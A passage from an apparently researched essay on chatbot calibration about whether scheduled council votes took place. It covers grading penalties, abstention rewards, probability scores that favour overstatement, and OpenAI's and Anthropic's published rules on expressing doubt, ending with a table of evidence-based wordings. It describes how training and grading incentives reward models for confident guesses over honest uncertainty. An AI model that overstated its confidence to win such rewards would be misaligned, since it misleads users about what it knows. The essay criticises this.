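| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | +0.89 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.78 |
| 75% | 3 | +0.56 |
| 90% | 9 | −0.10 |

(The paper gives the cost at 75% as 2, but its own formula makes it 3.)

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another incentive besides benchmarks, which is that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Changing the benchmarks would not remove this incentive.

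Announcing a penalty in the prompt may not be enough either. The "penalty-blind" study in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) let 11 leading models answer "I don't know" and, in the harshest version, warned them that a wrong answer would lose them 100 points. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), praising caution instead of confidence raised gpt-oss-20b's share of hedged answers from 4% to between 13% and 17%. With 24 runs in each condition, that is a change from one answer to three or four.

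Rewarding models for abstaining during training looks more promising. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

For scheduled events, the proposal has a more basic limit. At a target of 75%, it rewards the model for stating flatly that the vote took place, even without a report of it, because the penalty depends on whether the statement is true and not on the evidence for it. Kalai and colleagues accept that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" don't cover every way to express uncertainty. A grader that allows hedged answers could also check whether the model had a report of the outcome, and give full marks for "probably took place" if it had none.

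Scores for probabilities can also reward overstatement. SocietyBench's main score is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between the predicted probability and the result. If 90% of a set of votes take place, a model that gives each vote a 90% probability would score 82, while a model that claims certainty would score 90. Wang and colleagues found the same ranking of models when they rescored their results with the Brier score, which squares the gaps, so their comparison holds. But developers shouldn't train on the unsquared score.

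### What developers ask of their models

In their published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for honest expressions of doubt. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to base its confidence on evidence and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

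OpenAI's ranking gives its top place to an unhedged "the council voted" that turns out to be true, even if the model had seen only a preview of the vote. Anthropic's rule would count the same answer as a fault. OpenAI's ranking still gives a model a reason to hedge, because the model can't reliably predict which of its guesses will be right, but using the ranking to grade finished answers would reward lucky guesses. Neither rule shows how the models actually behave.

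### The cost of hedging everything

A hedge is useful only if the chatbot leaves it out of answers that don't need it. In the example of 1,000 votes, the search found a report 857 times, and 855 of those reports were true. Adding "but I can't be certain" to all 1,000 answers would cast doubt on the 855 true reports for the sake of the other cases. Users would also be unable to tell which 143 votes the search had found nothing for.

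Vague hedges are little better. Pratt and colleagues give the example of a pundit who says that a politician "could get elected" and can claim to have been right whatever happens. Saying "The vote may have taken place" when the chance is 89% is unhelpful for the same reason. If the chatbot says "probably" instead, a tester can check over many answers whether such events usually happened. But giving a figure for every claim soon sounds absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of someone who is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

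How sure a chatbot should be before it drops the hedge depends on what a mistake would cost. If a user only wants to know whether to look for a recording of the meeting, one good newspaper report is plenty. If the user is about to send out bills at the new tax rate, the chatbot should point to the council's minutes even when it has that report. In most other cases, the evidence can decide the wording:

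| What the chatbot has | Suitable answer |
|---|---|
| A report from after the vote | "The council passed the budget on Friday 6 March, according to Saturday's newspaper." |
| A notice from the council | "The council dropped Friday's vote and hasn't set a new date." |
| A preview, and a thorough search that found nothing | "The council planned to vote on 6 March. I would expect a report by now and found none, so the vote may not have gone ahead." |
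| A preview from just before the cutoff, and no search | "The council planned to vote on 6 March. It probably did, but my information ends at about that time." |
| A preview, on the day of the vote | "The vote is due today. I don't know whether it has started." |
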